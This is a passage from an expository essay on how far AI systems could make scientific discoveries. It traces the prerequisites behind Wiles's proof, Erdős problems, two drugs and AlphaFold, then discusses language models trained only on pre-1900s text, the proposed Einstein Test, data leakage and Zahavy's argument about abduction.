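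Ordinary numerals work in the same way. Writing 999 with only a sign for "one" takes 999 signs. Adding signs for ten and a hundred reduces this to 27, nine of each kind. Starting from the mathematical language of 1637, Fermat would have had to invent the layers of definitions that make a proof like Wiles's short enough to write. People needed three centuries to do that. A very fast thinker could create the definitions sooner but would still need them.

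### Theorems that were new

Proving a known theorem shows that a system can follow a plan, but not that it can find one. Claims of new results need more care because it is often hard to tell whether a result is new. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that the company's GPT-5 model had solved ten problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists these problems, replied that "open" on the site meant only that he knew of no solution. GPT-5 had found the solutions in published papers, and the executive deleted his post. The search was still useful because it connected people with existing answers they were looking for.

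In August 2026 Timothy Gowers, a leading British mathematician, raised another objection. According to The Next Web, he argued that the AI breakthroughs people usually quote are counterexamples, not proofs. A counterexample or a construction can be hard to find but easy to check, and it often needs no new theory. In 2025 Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 tables of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The previous record for this type of method was 49, which follows from a trick Volker Strassen published in 1969. Anyone can verify the new method by multiplying it out. AlphaEvolve needed Strassen's way of setting up the problem and a lot of searching, but no intermediate theorems.

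In January 2026 GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle, a proving system made by the company Harmonic, solved number 728 on Bloom's list and produced a proof in Lean. The problem asks when one product of factorials divides another (a factorial is a product such as 4! = 4 × 3 × 2 × 1). The main known result used in the proof is another theorem by Kummer, from 1852, which turns such questions into counting carries. The number of times a prime *p* divides (2*m*)!/(*m*!)² equals the number of carries when you add *m* to itself in base *p*. With *m* = 3, for example, the quotient is 720/36 = 20. In base 2 the sum is 11 + 11 = 110, with two carries, and 2 divides 20 twice. In base 5 it is 3 + 3 = 11, with one carry, and 5 divides 20 once.

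The system's new contribution was a counting argument showing that some *m* produces enough carries for all the relevant small primes at once. Erdős and Carl Pomerance had used similar arguments for related questions. The problem's main prerequisites were therefore a theorem more than 170 years old and a familiar method, which put it on the frontier. Many people could probably have solved it if they had tried, and the same is likely true of many other problems on the list, which has more than a thousand.

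In another checked example, Aksenov and colleagues used several language models to help prove their theorems, and a separate AI system, Aleph, verified the proofs in Lean. One theorem, about abbreviating strings of letters, shows that naming a vanishing share of all strings is enough to write every long string of length *r* with about (log *r*)² symbols. The proof chooses most of the names at random and uses two standard tools from probability theory. Its one substantial new step is a lemma that every long string contains a named piece that starts near the front and covers at least half of the string. Applying the lemma repeatedly to what remains soon uses up the string. Their paper does not distinguish the models' contributions from those of the four human authors.

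In both cases, the new part was small and the proof relied mostly on known theorems. This is also true of most papers by human mathematicians, so it isn't evidence of a limit on AI. AI companies have also made larger claims. According to The Next Web, OpenAI says its Astra model solved ten open problems, and Anthropic describes recent AI work on the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, as new mathematics.

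The Fermat run suggests that current systems can build thousands of intermediate results if a textbook identifies the major ones to aim for. With an unsolved problem, they would have to guess the major ones as well. Lean may help, because a system can test a guess by trying to prove it or the steps that lead to it. Anthropic reports that Claude appears to use partial formal proofs in this way when it works on new results. Some of these tests take only minutes, and none requires a laboratory.

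## A cancer drug and AlphaFold: discoveries built on thousands of minor contributions

Developing a drug, unlike checking a proof, requires laboratories, animals and patients, so it depends on results from many kinds of specialist, most of whom never work on the drug itself. A single company built AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, in a few years, but trained it on measurements that thousands of laboratories had made over half a century.

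### Two drugs and the papers behind them

American regulators approved ipilimumab in 2011 for advanced melanoma, a skin cancer. It is an antibody, a protein that sticks to one specific target. T cells, the immune cells that can kill tumours, carry a protein called CTLA-4 that acts as a brake. Ipilimumab blocks this protein. In 2012 regulators approved ivacaftor for cystic fibrosis, an inherited disease in which faulty channels let too little salt through the surface of cells. Ivacaftor helps some of these channels stay open.

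Williams, Lotia and colleagues (2015), in *From Scientific Discovery to Cures*, traced both drugs back through the literature. They collected the papers cited in each drug's clinical trials and application for approval, and then the papers those papers cited. They counted everyone who had written any of them.

| | Ipilimumab | Ivacaftor |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists | 7,067 | 2,857 |
| Affiliations | 5,666 | 2,516 |
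| Years between oldest and newest work | 104 | 59 |
| Scientists in the core | 15 | 33 |
| Articles linked to the core | 433 | 355 |

The affiliations include departments, so the number of separate institutions is smaller.

To find the core, the team gave each scientist two scores. The first rises with the number of papers the scientist has in the network and how often others cite them. The second compares this with the scientist's standing in similar networks on related topics, so that an immunologist who publishes a lot on many topics does not automatically rank highest. The 15 core scientists for ipilimumab are about 0.2% of the total, and their papers connect to 31% of the network. For ivacaftor, the core is 1.2% of the scientists, and their papers connect to 49% of the network.

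Gladstone Institutes, where the team worked, announced that ivacaftor "took" 2,900 scientists 60 years to develop. Tracing citations cannot establish that. If a drug's application and trials cite 50 papers, each of these cites 40 others, and each paper has four authors, two rounds of tracing give up to 2,050 papers and 8,200 authorships, whatever the drug and whether or not it works. A third round would give far more. Ho and colleagues, who traced eight vaccines in a similar way, stopped after three rounds, partly because they could no longer tell whether such distant work was relevant to the vaccine. The number of years is even less reliable, since a single old paper can add decades.

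Williams and colleagues also conclude that narrowly targeted funding is unlikely to produce enough knowledge for future cures. That may be true, but they cannot establish it from two successful drugs. They would have needed to trace some failures too, or to compare drugs from targeted programmes with other drugs.

The list of main steps towards ipilimumab is much shorter. French researchers described CTLA-4 in 1987 without knowing what it did. In the mid-1990s, the laboratories of James Allison and Jeffrey Bluestone showed that it restrains T cells, and in 1996 Allison's group reported that mice given an antibody against it could reject tumours. Each of these steps needed the one before. The drug also needed a way to make large amounts of a single antibody, which Georges Köhler and César Milstein had found in 1975, and mice engineered to make human antibodies, which two companies produced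 in 1994. These methods came from separate lines of work that didn't require knowledge of CTLA-4. So thousands of people may have contributed, but only a few of their results had to come in sequence.

### Working backwards from open heart surgery

In the 1970s the physiologist Julius Comroe and the anaesthetist Robert Dripps had tried to trace medical advances by asking experts instead of following citations. Their paper *Ben Franklin and Open Heart Surgery* (1974) describes how physicians and surgeons chose the ten most important advances in heart and lung medicine since 1945. For each advance, Comroe and Dripps then asked, "What had to be learned before the next step could follow?"

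For open heart surgery they listed 25 bodies of knowledge, including blood groups, anaesthesia, X-ray diagnosis and antibiotics. Surgeons also needed a machine to pump blood and add oxygen to it while the heart stood still. John Gibbon began to build one in 1934, the year pure, potent heparin became available. Without a drug like heparin, which stops blood from clotting, even a perfect pump would have failed. Jay McLean, a student, had found heparin in liver while studying a substance that makes blood clot. Two researchers in Toronto set out to purify it in 1933 because physiologists wanted it for experiments. Gibbon was thinking of a patient who had died from a clot in the lung, not of heart surgery.

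Other results were in print for decades before anyone used them on patients. In 1899 Jean-Louis Prevost and Frédéric Battelli used an electric shock to stop dogs' hearts from pumping and a stronger one to restore the rhythm. Their work had no effect until 1930, when a professor at Johns Hopkins translated it for two colleagues who were studying electric shock. Such results were available, but the people who could have used them did not know about them, so a well-read newcomer could have saved decades without discovering anything new.

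Comroe and Dripps published their main results in *Science* in 1976, after Dripps had died. According to Speaking of Research's *In defense of “The scientific basis for the support of biomedical science”* (2010), a blog post from a group that defends animal research, they examined 4,000 articles and judged 2,500 of them essential. The full report, as Comroe (1979) described it in a letter, lists 663 key articles and about 130 bodies of knowledge. They classed 62% of the key articles as basic research, meaning work on how the body or nature functions, and found that 41% had no clinical aim at the time. These figures are compatible because a study of how the heart works can be basic research and still have a clinical aim. At least 21% of the key articles must have been both basic and clinically aimed.

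Both men wanted to defend basic research, and they were partly answering a 1966 study in which the US Department of Defense looked at how 20 weapons came about and found that university research had contributed very little. But according to the same study, few of the advances could have happened without the physics and mathematics of the 1930s, so the conclusion depended on how far back the department looked.

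Richard Smith complained in 1987 that the 1976 study did not explain how its authors had chosen their experts or counted the votes. Grant, Green and Mason (2003), in *From Bedside to Bench*, tried to repeat the study for the intensive care of newborn babies and concluded that the published method was not repeatable, reliable or valid. They then tried an automatic method, which followed citations backwards and kept only the most cited 5% of papers in each generation. By that method, only 2% to 21% of the research behind the advances was basic.

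That figure is no more trustworthy than 62%. Grant and colleagues sorted papers by the journal they appeared in and could not classify about 40% of them. A reader of the blog post pointed out that the team had counted the journal *Immunology* as clinical, although it mostly publishes basic research. Grant later told the post's author that he had come to find the method "too crude". The percentages depend so much on definitions that we can learn little from them about how medicine advances. The lists of what surgeons needed are more useful, because other people can challenge each item.

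### Why citations mislead in both directions

Williams and colleagues assume that the applications and trials cite the work that was critical to the drug, and that earlier rounds of citations identify the most important discoveries behind it. But authors also cite papers to introduce a topic, acknowledge a rival or satisfy a reviewer, and they sometimes copy references from other papers. These errors multiply with each step back through the citations. If only a third of each paper's references are to work its authors needed, only one in nine two-step paths in a citation network consists entirely of real dependencies, and only one in 27 three-step paths does.

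Authors also often don't cite results that everyone uses. Biologists rarely cite Watson and Crick when they mention the double helix, and astronomers who apply general relativity rarely cite Einstein. Merton called this "obliteration by incorporation", because a result becomes such common knowledge that people forget its source. Tracing citations can therefore miss the thermometer and include a dozen papers that the drug's developers never opened.

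The two errors don't cancel out, because they affect different kinds of work. Unnecessary citations mostly add recent papers on the same topic. Missing citations are mostly to old, general results, which are the most likely to be part of every route to a discovery. A trace is therefore weakest at finding logical dependence, the kind of dependence that would hold back even a very capable researcher.

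A missing citation can also mean that nothing was passed on. Between 1902 and 1910, the surgeon Alexis Carrel developed nearly every technique of modern blood vessel surgery. He published in English in leading journals and won a Nobel Prize in 1912. Yet Comroe and Dripps noticed that the classic reports of the "new" operations in the 1950s did not mention him. Those surgeons may have learned his methods from teachers who no longer knew the source, or worked them out again themselves. Their work depended historically on Carrel's only in the first case, and we can't tell from the reference lists which case it was.

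Some contributions leave no paper to cite. Instrument makers, animal breeders and technicians seldom appear as authors, and laboratories rarely publish the failed experiments that showed their colleagues what to avoid. Ho and colleagues add that databases lack many documents, such as preprints and press releases.

### An attempt to record prerequisites directly

*The Scientific Contribution Graph* (Jansen, 2026) tries to separate the results a paper builds on from those it only mentions. A language model reads each paper and lists its contributions, about nine on average, such as a new method, dataset or finding. It also lists the earlier results that each contribution builds on, according to the text. For example, if the text says that a new model modifies an algorithm by Smith, the language model looks for the algorithm among the contributions in Smith's paper and links the new model to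 it. The graph contains 6 million contributions from 655,000 papers, with 36 million links.

This is much closer to a map of prerequisites than a citation network is. It can show that a dataset in one paper depended on how another paper defined a problem, not on the rest of that paper. About a third of the prerequisites the model extracts are earlier contributions in the same paper, which no citation would record.

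Jansen checked 149 extracted prerequisites by hand and found 10 of them wrong, usually because the connection was weak or pointed the wrong way. The system had missed 9 others. He also used two other language models to check a sample of 250 links. One rejected 4% and the other 12%, but only 3% were rejected by both, so the true error rate is uncertain. These are good results, although Jansen designed the system and did the hand check himself.

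The graph still depends on what authors write, so the model can't extract a result they took for granted and left out. The links also record only what people say they used, not whether they could have made the discovery another way. No one could yet use the graph to repeat the study of ipilimumab, because it started from papers on computational linguistics and includes only open-access work, while much of the biomedical literature is behind paywalls.

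Jansen also used the graph to test whether language models can predict prerequisites. Each model received a description of a new result and 100 earlier ones, and had to rank the true prerequisites highest. The score is the mean average precision. For example, if a model ranks the three true prerequisites first, third and sixth, the shares of correct answers down to those ranks are 1/1, 2/3 and 3/6, which average 0.72. Random ranking scored 0.12. On papers published after its training data ended, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.48, while GPT-4o-mini, an older model, scored 0.14.

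The improvement is large, but the task is easier than planning research. The description contains the idea, and someone has already found the right prerequisites and put them among the 100, while a scientist at the frontier has neither the idea nor the prerequisites. The scoring may sometimes be too strict, because a model gets no credit for choosing a result that would have worked by a different route.

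### The problem AlphaFold addressed

A protein is a chain of smaller molecules called amino acids, which come in 20 common types. The chain folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein can do. Around 1960 Christian Anfinsen and his colleagues unfolded an enzyme with chemicals, removed the chemicals and found that the enzyme refolded and worked again. The sequence of amino acids therefore seemed to be enough to determine the shape.

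It was still very hard to calculate a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence. If each amino acid in a chain of 100 could take only three positions, there would be 3¹⁰⁰ possible shapes, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷. One approach was to simulate the forces between the atoms. In 2011 a team at D. E. Shaw Research in New York managed this for 12 proteins of at most 80 amino acids, using a supercomputer built for the purpose. Most proteins are larger and fold more slowly.

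DeepMind, Google's AI company in London, instead trained a neural network on proteins with known shapes so that it could predict the shapes of others. Almost everything this required came from outside the company.

| What AlphaFold 2 needed | Who supplied it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence that sequence determines shape | Anfinsen and colleagues | around 1960 |
| About 170,000 known structures | laboratories worldwide, through the Protein Data Bank | 1971–2020 |
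| Billions of protein sequences | genome projects and surveys of microbes | mostly after 2000 |
| A way to infer which parts of a protein touch | several groups of physicists and biologists | 1994–2011 |
| A fair test of predictions | John Moult and colleagues, through CASP | from 1994 |
| Attention networks | AI researchers, including a team at Google | 2014–2017 |

The Protein Data Bank is a public archive that opened in 1971 with seven structures. To add one, researchers usually had to purify a protein, crystallize it and work out the positions of its atoms from the way the crystal scattered X-rays, which could take years. The archive's American managers estimated that replacing a structure would cost about $100,000 on average. At that rate, replacing the 170,000 structures that DeepMind could use would cost about $17 billion. By comparison, the final training of AlphaFold 2 took about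 11 days on 128 processor cores. Renting those would have cost tens of thousands of dollars, not counting salaries and earlier attempts.

### Positions that change together

The sequence databases matter because related species have related proteins. Suppose two amino acids touch inside a protein, one large and one small. If a mutation replaces the small one with a larger one, the protein may no longer fit together unless the large one is also replaced with a smaller one. Over millions of years, positions that touch therefore tend to change together. Biologists can line up the same protein from thousands of species, look for pairs of positions that vary together, and infer which ones are close together in the folded protein.

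Researchers tried this in 1994, but many of the pairs they found were not in contact. If position A touches B and B touches C, then A and C will also seem to vary together. Suppose the correlation is 0.8 between A and B and also between B and C, and that A and C influence each other only through B. The correlation between A and C is then 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, high enough to look like a contact. Statisticians can remove the part that B explains:

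(*r*ₐ꜀ − *r*ₐᵦ*r*ᵦ꜀) / √((1 − *r*ₐᵦ²)(1 − *r*ᵦ꜀²)) = (0.64 − 0.64) / 0.36 = 0.

Between 2009 and 2011, several groups found practical ways to do this for all the positions in a protein at once. Physicists already knew the mathematics from using similar models for magnets. But the method needs many related sequences to tell real correlations from chance, and few protein families had enough until DNA sequencing became cheap.

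AlphaFold 2 replaces these formulas with a network that reads the aligned sequences and learns which patterns indicate that two positions are close. The network uses attention, a technique from language processing that calculates how much each item should draw on every other item. DeepMind added steps that compare positions in threes, which helps keep the network's distance estimates consistent. For example, if A is 5 units from B and B is 5 from C, then A cannot be more than 10 from C.

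In a 2021 *Nature* paper, John Jumper and his colleagues at DeepMind tested how much AlphaFold depends on related sequences. Its accuracy dropped sharply for proteins with fewer than about 30 related sequences, while having more than about 100 brought little further gain. They also retrained the network with individual parts missing and found that no single part of the design explained its success. It did almost as well without known structures of similar proteins to copy from, and somewhat worse when it received only summary statistics about pairs of positions instead of the sequences themselves.

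Meta's ESMFold, from 2022, predicts a protein's structure from one sequence, without searching databases for related ones. It still depends on sequence data, because its developers first trained its language model on tens of millions of protein sequences. It was also less accurate than AlphaFold 2, especially for proteins unlike those in its training data.

### Two contests

CASP is a contest held every two years in which teams predict protein structures that laboratories have solved but not yet published. Because teams can't fit their methods to the answers, researchers can see which ideas work. The main score is the average of the percentages of amino acids that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions. (An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and DeepMind puts the width of a carbon atom at about 1.4 ångströms.) Moult has suggested that a score of about 90 is comparable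 with the results of experiments.

DeepMind first competed at CASP13 in 2018. On the hardest proteins, those with no similar known structure, the first AlphaFold had a median score of 58.9, compared with 52.5 and 52.4 for the next two teams. It used a neural network to predict distances between amino acids from positions that vary together across related sequences, and rivals were already working on similar ideas.

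At CASP14 in 2020, AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4 across all proteins and 87.0 on the hardest ones. Its typical error for the main chain was 0.96 ångströms, compared with 2.8 for the next best method. DeepMind's lead had been slight in 2018 but was now large, although all the teams had access to the same public structures and sequences.

### How far ahead DeepMind was

Neither lead lasted long. By January 2020, a group that included David Baker's laboratory in Seattle had published a method that did better than the first AlphaFold on the CASP13 proteins. After CASP14, DeepMind outlined AlphaFold 2 in a short talk, and Baker's laboratory used those ideas to build RoseTTAFold, which came close to AlphaFold 2 in accuracy. Both teams published their papers on 15 July 2021, less than eight months after the contest.

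RoseTTAFold's developers knew that the problem was solvable and roughly how DeepMind had solved it, so their work is not a case of multiple discovery. But it shows that other laboratories had the necessary data and skills. The CASP14 results better indicate where those laboratories stood without that help. The next best error there was almost three times as large as DeepMind's. Given how fast academic groups were improving, they might have needed another two to five years to reach the same accuracy, but this is a guess.

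AlphaFold 2 mostly combined available results for the first time. DeepMind supplied some missing pieces, and other people have since used parts of its network to design new proteins. Those parts count as prerequisites under the rule that any separately usable idea does, so AlphaFold 2 was a small leap. DeepMind also had advantages that have little to do with insight. It could keep a large team of engineers on one problem for years and give them all the computing power they needed, which few university laboratories could do.

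Protein structures were AlphaFold's most expensive prerequisite, but it may not have needed as many as it used. Researchers who rebuilt the system as OpenFold trained it on a random 10,000 protein chains, less than a tenth of the full set, and early in training it reached nearly the same accuracy as with the full set. The Protein Data Bank already held about 10,000 structures around 1999. Those were less varied than a random sample from 2021, so they might not have been enough. But if they were, the next two decades of crystallography did not determine when AlphaFold could be built. The sequences, computer chips and attention networks it relied on all came after 1999, and any of them could have been what delayed it.

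A very capable researcher in 1999 might have invented attention networks, but could not have worked out the DNA sequences of millions of unknown microbes by thought alone. Simulating how proteins fold would not have required those sequences, but it would have taken far more computing power than anyone had.

### What predictions cannot replace

In 2022 DeepMind and its partners released predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins, nearly all those known at the time, but the predictions vary in reliability. In AlphaFold 2's first predictions for human proteins, 58% of the amino acids were predicted with at least high confidence, and 36% with very high confidence. Many of the rest belong to stretches that have no single fixed shape to predict.

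In 2023 Thomas Terwilliger and his colleagues compared some of AlphaFold's confident predictions directly with X-ray measurements. The errors were typically about twice as large as those in good experimental structures, and about a tenth of the most confident predictions had serious mistakes. They recommended treating a prediction as a hypothesis. It can still save a great deal of work, because crystallographers can often use it to interpret data that they could not interpret before.

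Many proteins also work by changing shape, and AlphaFold 2 usually gives one shape. Newer systems address some of these gaps. AlphaFold 3, from 2024, also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and possible drugs, and in 2025 academic and industrial groups released models that estimate a protein's range of shapes or how tightly a drug binds. These models tend to do worse on molecules unlike the ones they were trained on, so new experiments are still needed to train them and check their predictions. As of 2026, structural biologists still add thousands of measured structures to the Protein Data Bank every year.

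Researchers also can tell little from a protein's structure about what it does in the body, and drug developers still need clinical trials to find out whether blocking it helps patients. Even if the discoverers of CTLA-4 had known its exact shape in 1987, they would not have known that it was a brake. Allison, Bluestone and their colleagues learned that from experiments on living cells and mice.

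## Language models trained on text from before a discovery

A language model learns only from the text its builders give it, so AI researchers can train one only on text from before a discovery and see whether it makes the discovery. Historians cannot run the similar experiment of repeating 1905 without the work of Lorentz or Fizeau to see what Einstein would have done.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed training a system on knowledge up to 1911 and seeing whether it comes up with general relativity, as Einstein had by 1915. He treats this as a test of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do anything a human mind can.

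### The Einstein Test

In May 2026 five academics published a more detailed protocol, the Einstein Test. The builders of an AI system first hand over its design and training procedure. A committee of experts then picks a historical breakthrough and collects everything known before it and nothing later. The system can train on this collection and consult it during the test. The examiners also tell it which problems scientists of the time were trying to solve.

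Other experts act as research assistants. They supply any experimental result the system requests, provided that scientists of the period had it or could have obtained it. If the experiment was beyond the instruments of the period, the system may design another, which the assistants must get carried out. The test ends when the system reports success, insists on a wrong answer or gives up. To pass, the system must produce something formally equivalent to the historical discovery, or better.

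The rule about experiments lets a system supply missing measurements as well as combine known ones. But the system gets any recorded result immediately, so the test does not measure how long a fast thinker would have to wait for observations.

What counts as a pass is also less clear than it seems. Poincaré's 1905 equations were formally equivalent to Einstein's, so he would presumably pass even though he still believed in the aether. If the examiners also require the new view of time, they have to judge explanations, which physicists still disagree about. The protocol leaves other questions open, such as how much time and computing power the system gets and how many breakthroughs it must reproduce.

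### The models so far

Michael Hla trained a model called GPT-1900 for his project Machina Mirabilis. He wanted to know whether a model that had read only text from before 1900 could arrive at quantum theory or relativity. GPT-1900 has 3.29 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Hla described the results of landmark experiments to it and asked it to explain them. By his account, it sometimes answered that light comes in definite quantities of energy, or that gravity and acceleration are locally equivalent, but it was too small to reason properly.

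*GPT-1905*, which he wrote under the name mhla, describes a second model of the same size, which he trained on about 40 billion tokens from books and newspapers published before 1905. Its training text covers Lorentz's electron theory and Planck's early work but not special relativity. He reports no discovery test for this model.

Other groups have built larger models, mostly for other purposes. A team of economic historians trained Ranke-4B, a family of models with cutoffs between 1913 and 1946, on 80 billion tokens. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) presents TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion parameters and was trained on 54 billion tokens published between 1700 and 1913. Luo and colleagues tested its common sense, its knowledge of history and school science, and its ability to follow instructions. Its cutoff is too late for a test of special relativity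 but would nearly suit a test of general relativity.

The largest of these models is talkie-1930, by Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford. It has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of text from before 1931. That text includes special and general relativity, so its builders instead tested it on Python, a programming language from 1991. They showed it examples of Python and asked it to write short programs. It failed at most of them but managed a few very simple ones. In one case it turned a program that encodes messages into one that decodes them by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. This shows that the model can learn a little from examples of something it has never seen, which is much easier than discovering something new.

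These results are weak evidence of what a large model could do. Luo and colleagues gave several models multiple-choice science questions written for schoolchildren. Most have four options, so guessing gets about 25% right.

| Model | Text up to | Parameters | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 37% | 24% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 43% | 28% |
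| talkie-1930 | 1930 | 13 billion | 56% | 36% |
| Qwen3-4B (a modern model) | 2025 | 4 billion | 77% | 52% |

On the harder questions, GPT-1900 does no better than guessing. If such a model fails to discover relativity, the most likely reason is that it is very weak at physics in general. Nobody would expect a modern model of that size to find a new theory of gravity either, even though it was trained on far more text.

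The modern style of the questions explains part of the gap. When Luo's team rewrote a set of common-sense questions in nineteenth-century prose, TypewriterLM's score rose from 36% to 40%, while Qwen3-4B's fell from 66% to 54%. But models trained on old text also have much less to learn from. Alibaba trained Qwen3 on about 36 trillion tokens, more than 600 times as many as TypewriterLM's builders could collect. Researchers can't close the gap just by spending more money, because the amount of text written before 1913 is fixed. They would have to digitise more of what survives or find ways for models to learn more from less text.

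The existing collections also lack much of what Einstein read. TypewriterLM's training text is in English, with nearly 98% from books in Harvard's library and 0.13% from Royal Society scientific papers. Lorentz's 1895 book, Minkowski's lectures and most of Einstein's papers were in German, and Ricci and Levi-Civita published their calculus in French. To remove scanning errors, Luo and colleagues also discarded passages with a high proportion of symbols, which probably removed many equations. Most prerequisites of general relativity were in print by 1911, but the training text of a model like this one would include few of them.

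### Text from the future

Even a small amount of later text could reveal the discovery to the model. Levine's model can name the American president of 1936, although its training text should stop in 1930. Luo and colleagues traced two of their leaks, the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to dates in library records. Libraries often file a journal or other series under the year it began, so a volume from the 1960s can carry a date before 1913.

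This is a particular problem for a physics test. The *Philosophical Magazine*, where many British physicists published, began in 1798, so a 1920 volume explaining general relativity could pass the same filter.

To measure leakage, Luo and colleagues asked each model about 1,744 historical events. The version of TypewriterLM that leaked most showed some knowledge of 0.6% of the events after 1913, or about seven, but of only 20% of the events before 1913. Its training text may therefore contain more leaks than its answers revealed, and a well-aimed question could still bring some of them out. The subject of the leaks also matters more than their number, since one paragraph about curved spacetime would compromise a test of scientific discovery more than a whole book about Czechoslovakia.

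Builders can also introduce modern ideas after the main training. A newly trained model only continues text, so builders usually teach it to answer questions by training it on sample answers from a modern model. Luo and colleagues report that GPT-1900 was trained on such answers. If its output then compares gravity to acceleration, the idea may have come from the modern model.

Luo's team tried to prevent this by taking sample answers from old documents. Every word in an answer had to appear in the source passage, apart from a short list of function words such as "the" and "thou". Claude, a modern model, still wrote the first thousand questions for these answers, and the team checked them for signs of later knowledge.

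### Hints in the question

Examiners who know the answer can also give it away through their questions. The Einstein Test's protocol warns against such a "guiding hand", but suggests that a system trying to rediscover special relativity be asked to explain time dilation, the slowing of moving clocks. Nobody had observed this in 1905, and most physicists found it a surprising consequence of Einstein's theory. Asking why moving clocks run slow would therefore reveal much of the discovery.

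Hla's questions raise a similar problem. The experiments he described are famous now because they turned out to matter, but a physicist in 1900 had to pick them out from hundreds of other unexplained results. Even a neutral question reveals that there is something to find. Baker's laboratory had the same advantage when it built RoseTTAFold after hearing that AlphaFold 2 worked.

A judge who knows the answer can also pick out a lucky guess. If a model produces the right idea once in 1,000 attempts and someone generates 5,000 answers, about five will contain it, and a modern reader will spot them immediately. Einstein had to recognise the right idea among his own wrong ones without already knowing the answer. The Einstein Test partly deals with this problem, because it ends as soon as the system insists on a wrong answer.

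### Disguising a known discovery

Researchers could avoid training on old text if they could disguise a historical problem so well that a modern model did not recognise it. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (October 2026) includes a small experiment of this kind, in which an OpenAI model with 20 billion parameters had to tell a reinterpretation from a rival explanation. A reinterpretation makes the same predictions as the existing theory with fewer assumptions. Einstein's theory, for example, made the same predictions as Lorentz's without assuming an aether.

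The experiment used three historical episodes and two invented ones. The model chose between two candidates each time, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. In the first condition, everything had its usual name. In the second, new labels replaced all the names, but the model still saw how well each candidate fitted the data. In the third, the model saw the new labels but not how well the candidates fitted.

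| Episode | Named | Disguised, with fit | Disguised, without fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Einstein or Lorentz's aether | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Quasicrystals or ordinary crystals grown together | 100% | 50% | 42% |
| Dark energy or dust dimming distant stars | 67% | 42% | 50% |
| Two invented episodes | 83% | 25% | 38% |
| All 60 trials | 87% | 48% | 53% |

Changing the names did not hide relativity, because the expression 1/√(1 − *v*²) is recognisable whichever letters are used. Anyone testing a modern model on relativity would therefore have to hide the mathematics as well as the names, which would remove most of the problem.

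The paper concludes that on these episodes the model behaves as if it were remembering rather than judging, and does not extend the claim to other cases. Memory explains the quasicrystal result well, but not the results for the invented episodes, which the model could hardly have read about. The score fell on those too, from 83% to 25%. Ordinary physical terms probably help a model to reason as well as to remember, just as a physicist would struggle with a paper that used nonsense words for "mass" and "charge". Excluding relativity, the model's overall score drops from 48% to 35% (17 of 48 trials), so it tended to prefer the wrong candidate in the remaining episodes.

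The same paper surveys 14 automated discovery systems, including AlphaFold and a 1981 program that found laws in tables of data. None of them takes a theory that already fits the data and returns one that fits equally well with less structure, which is what Einstein did in 1905. But the survey covers only what each system was reported to do, so one of them might still be adapted to do this.

### Zahavy's argument about the jump

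Zahavy argues that a language model, however well designed, could not pass Hassabis's kind of test. He distinguishes three kinds of inference, following the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. Deduction is working out what follows from a rule. If all the beans in a bag are white, a handful from it will be white. Induction is finding a rule in many examples. Someone who draws many white handfuls can infer that the whole bag is white. Abduction is inventing an explanation for something surprising. Someone who finds white beans on a table next to the bag can infer that they came from it.

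Zahavy thinks language models are good at induction and increasingly good at deduction. He concedes that a model could probably derive general relativity from the physical assumptions Einstein had in 1915. But induction could not have supplied those assumptions. Newton's theory fitted all the data except Mercury's orbit, so a system that only improved the fit would have had almost no error to reduce. Deduction could not have supplied the assumptions either, since it needs assumptions to start from.

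Zahavy divides the remaining kind of reasoning, abduction, into two types, according to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions but world models might*. Language models can already choose the best explanation from known candidates, as a doctor does with symptoms, but he argues that they cannot invent a cause that nobody has yet put into words. Einstein did this by imagining how it feels to fall, and a model that has only read about falling lacks that feeling. Zahavy suggests giving AI systems simulated worlds in which they can act, for instance by cutting a lift's cable and seeing what happens. The machine-learning conference ICML lists his essay under *Position*, a category for papers that argue a case.

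Zahavy's argument about the data is sound but incomplete. Physicists had reason to replace Newton's theory because it contradicted special relativity. He thinks an AI system could detect this kind of contradiction.

The claim about bodily feeling is weaker. Einstein recalled imagining a falling man, but this cannot show that he needed the sensation of falling rather than the idea of it. Part of the idea had been in print since 1687, when Newton noted in the *Principia* that bodies accelerating equally in the same direction move relative to one another as if they were not accelerating. A system that had read this, and knew that gravity accelerates all bodies equally, could in principle conclude that gravity disappears for someone in free fall, though it would still have to see why this matters.

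### The replies

Several people replied to Zahavy in August 2026. *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (Balani and Panda, 2026) summarises a post by Yong Zheng-Xin, who pointed out that physicists can reach Einstein's equations from the spin-2 particle, mostly by deduction. However, this route needs quantum mechanics, so it would not help a model trained only on text up to 1911.

In *Abduction Without a Body* (2026), Michael Farmer accepts that some discoveries may need physical interaction but denies that all do. His exception is "identity abduction", which means recognizing that two things people had described separately are the same thing. Balani and Panda suggest that the equivalence principle may be an example, since it treats inertial and gravitational mass as the same quantity.

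Farmer also proposes a program to look for such identities. It would rewrite ideas from different fields in a common notation, search for matching patterns, propose that two matching things are the same, and try to refute that. By default it would make no claim. Farmer presents this as a plan for testing and does not claim that current models are creative in general. The program is a promising way to find results that are already on the frontier, because both halves of an identity must exist before anyone can match them.

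Balani and Panda offer Max Planck as a counterexample to Zahavy, because Planck did not have to imagine any bodily experience to make his discovery. In 1900 he explained the light from hot objects by assuming that they exchange energy only in fixed amounts, *E* = *hν*, where *ν* is the frequency of the light and *h* a new constant. Balani and Panda argue that language models can't make such leaps for a different reason, which is that a system will abandon a basic rule only if it is penalized more for larger errors. Planck could not tolerate classical physics' prediction that a hot object emits infinite energy, but a language model uses the same energy to produce a wrong word as a right one.

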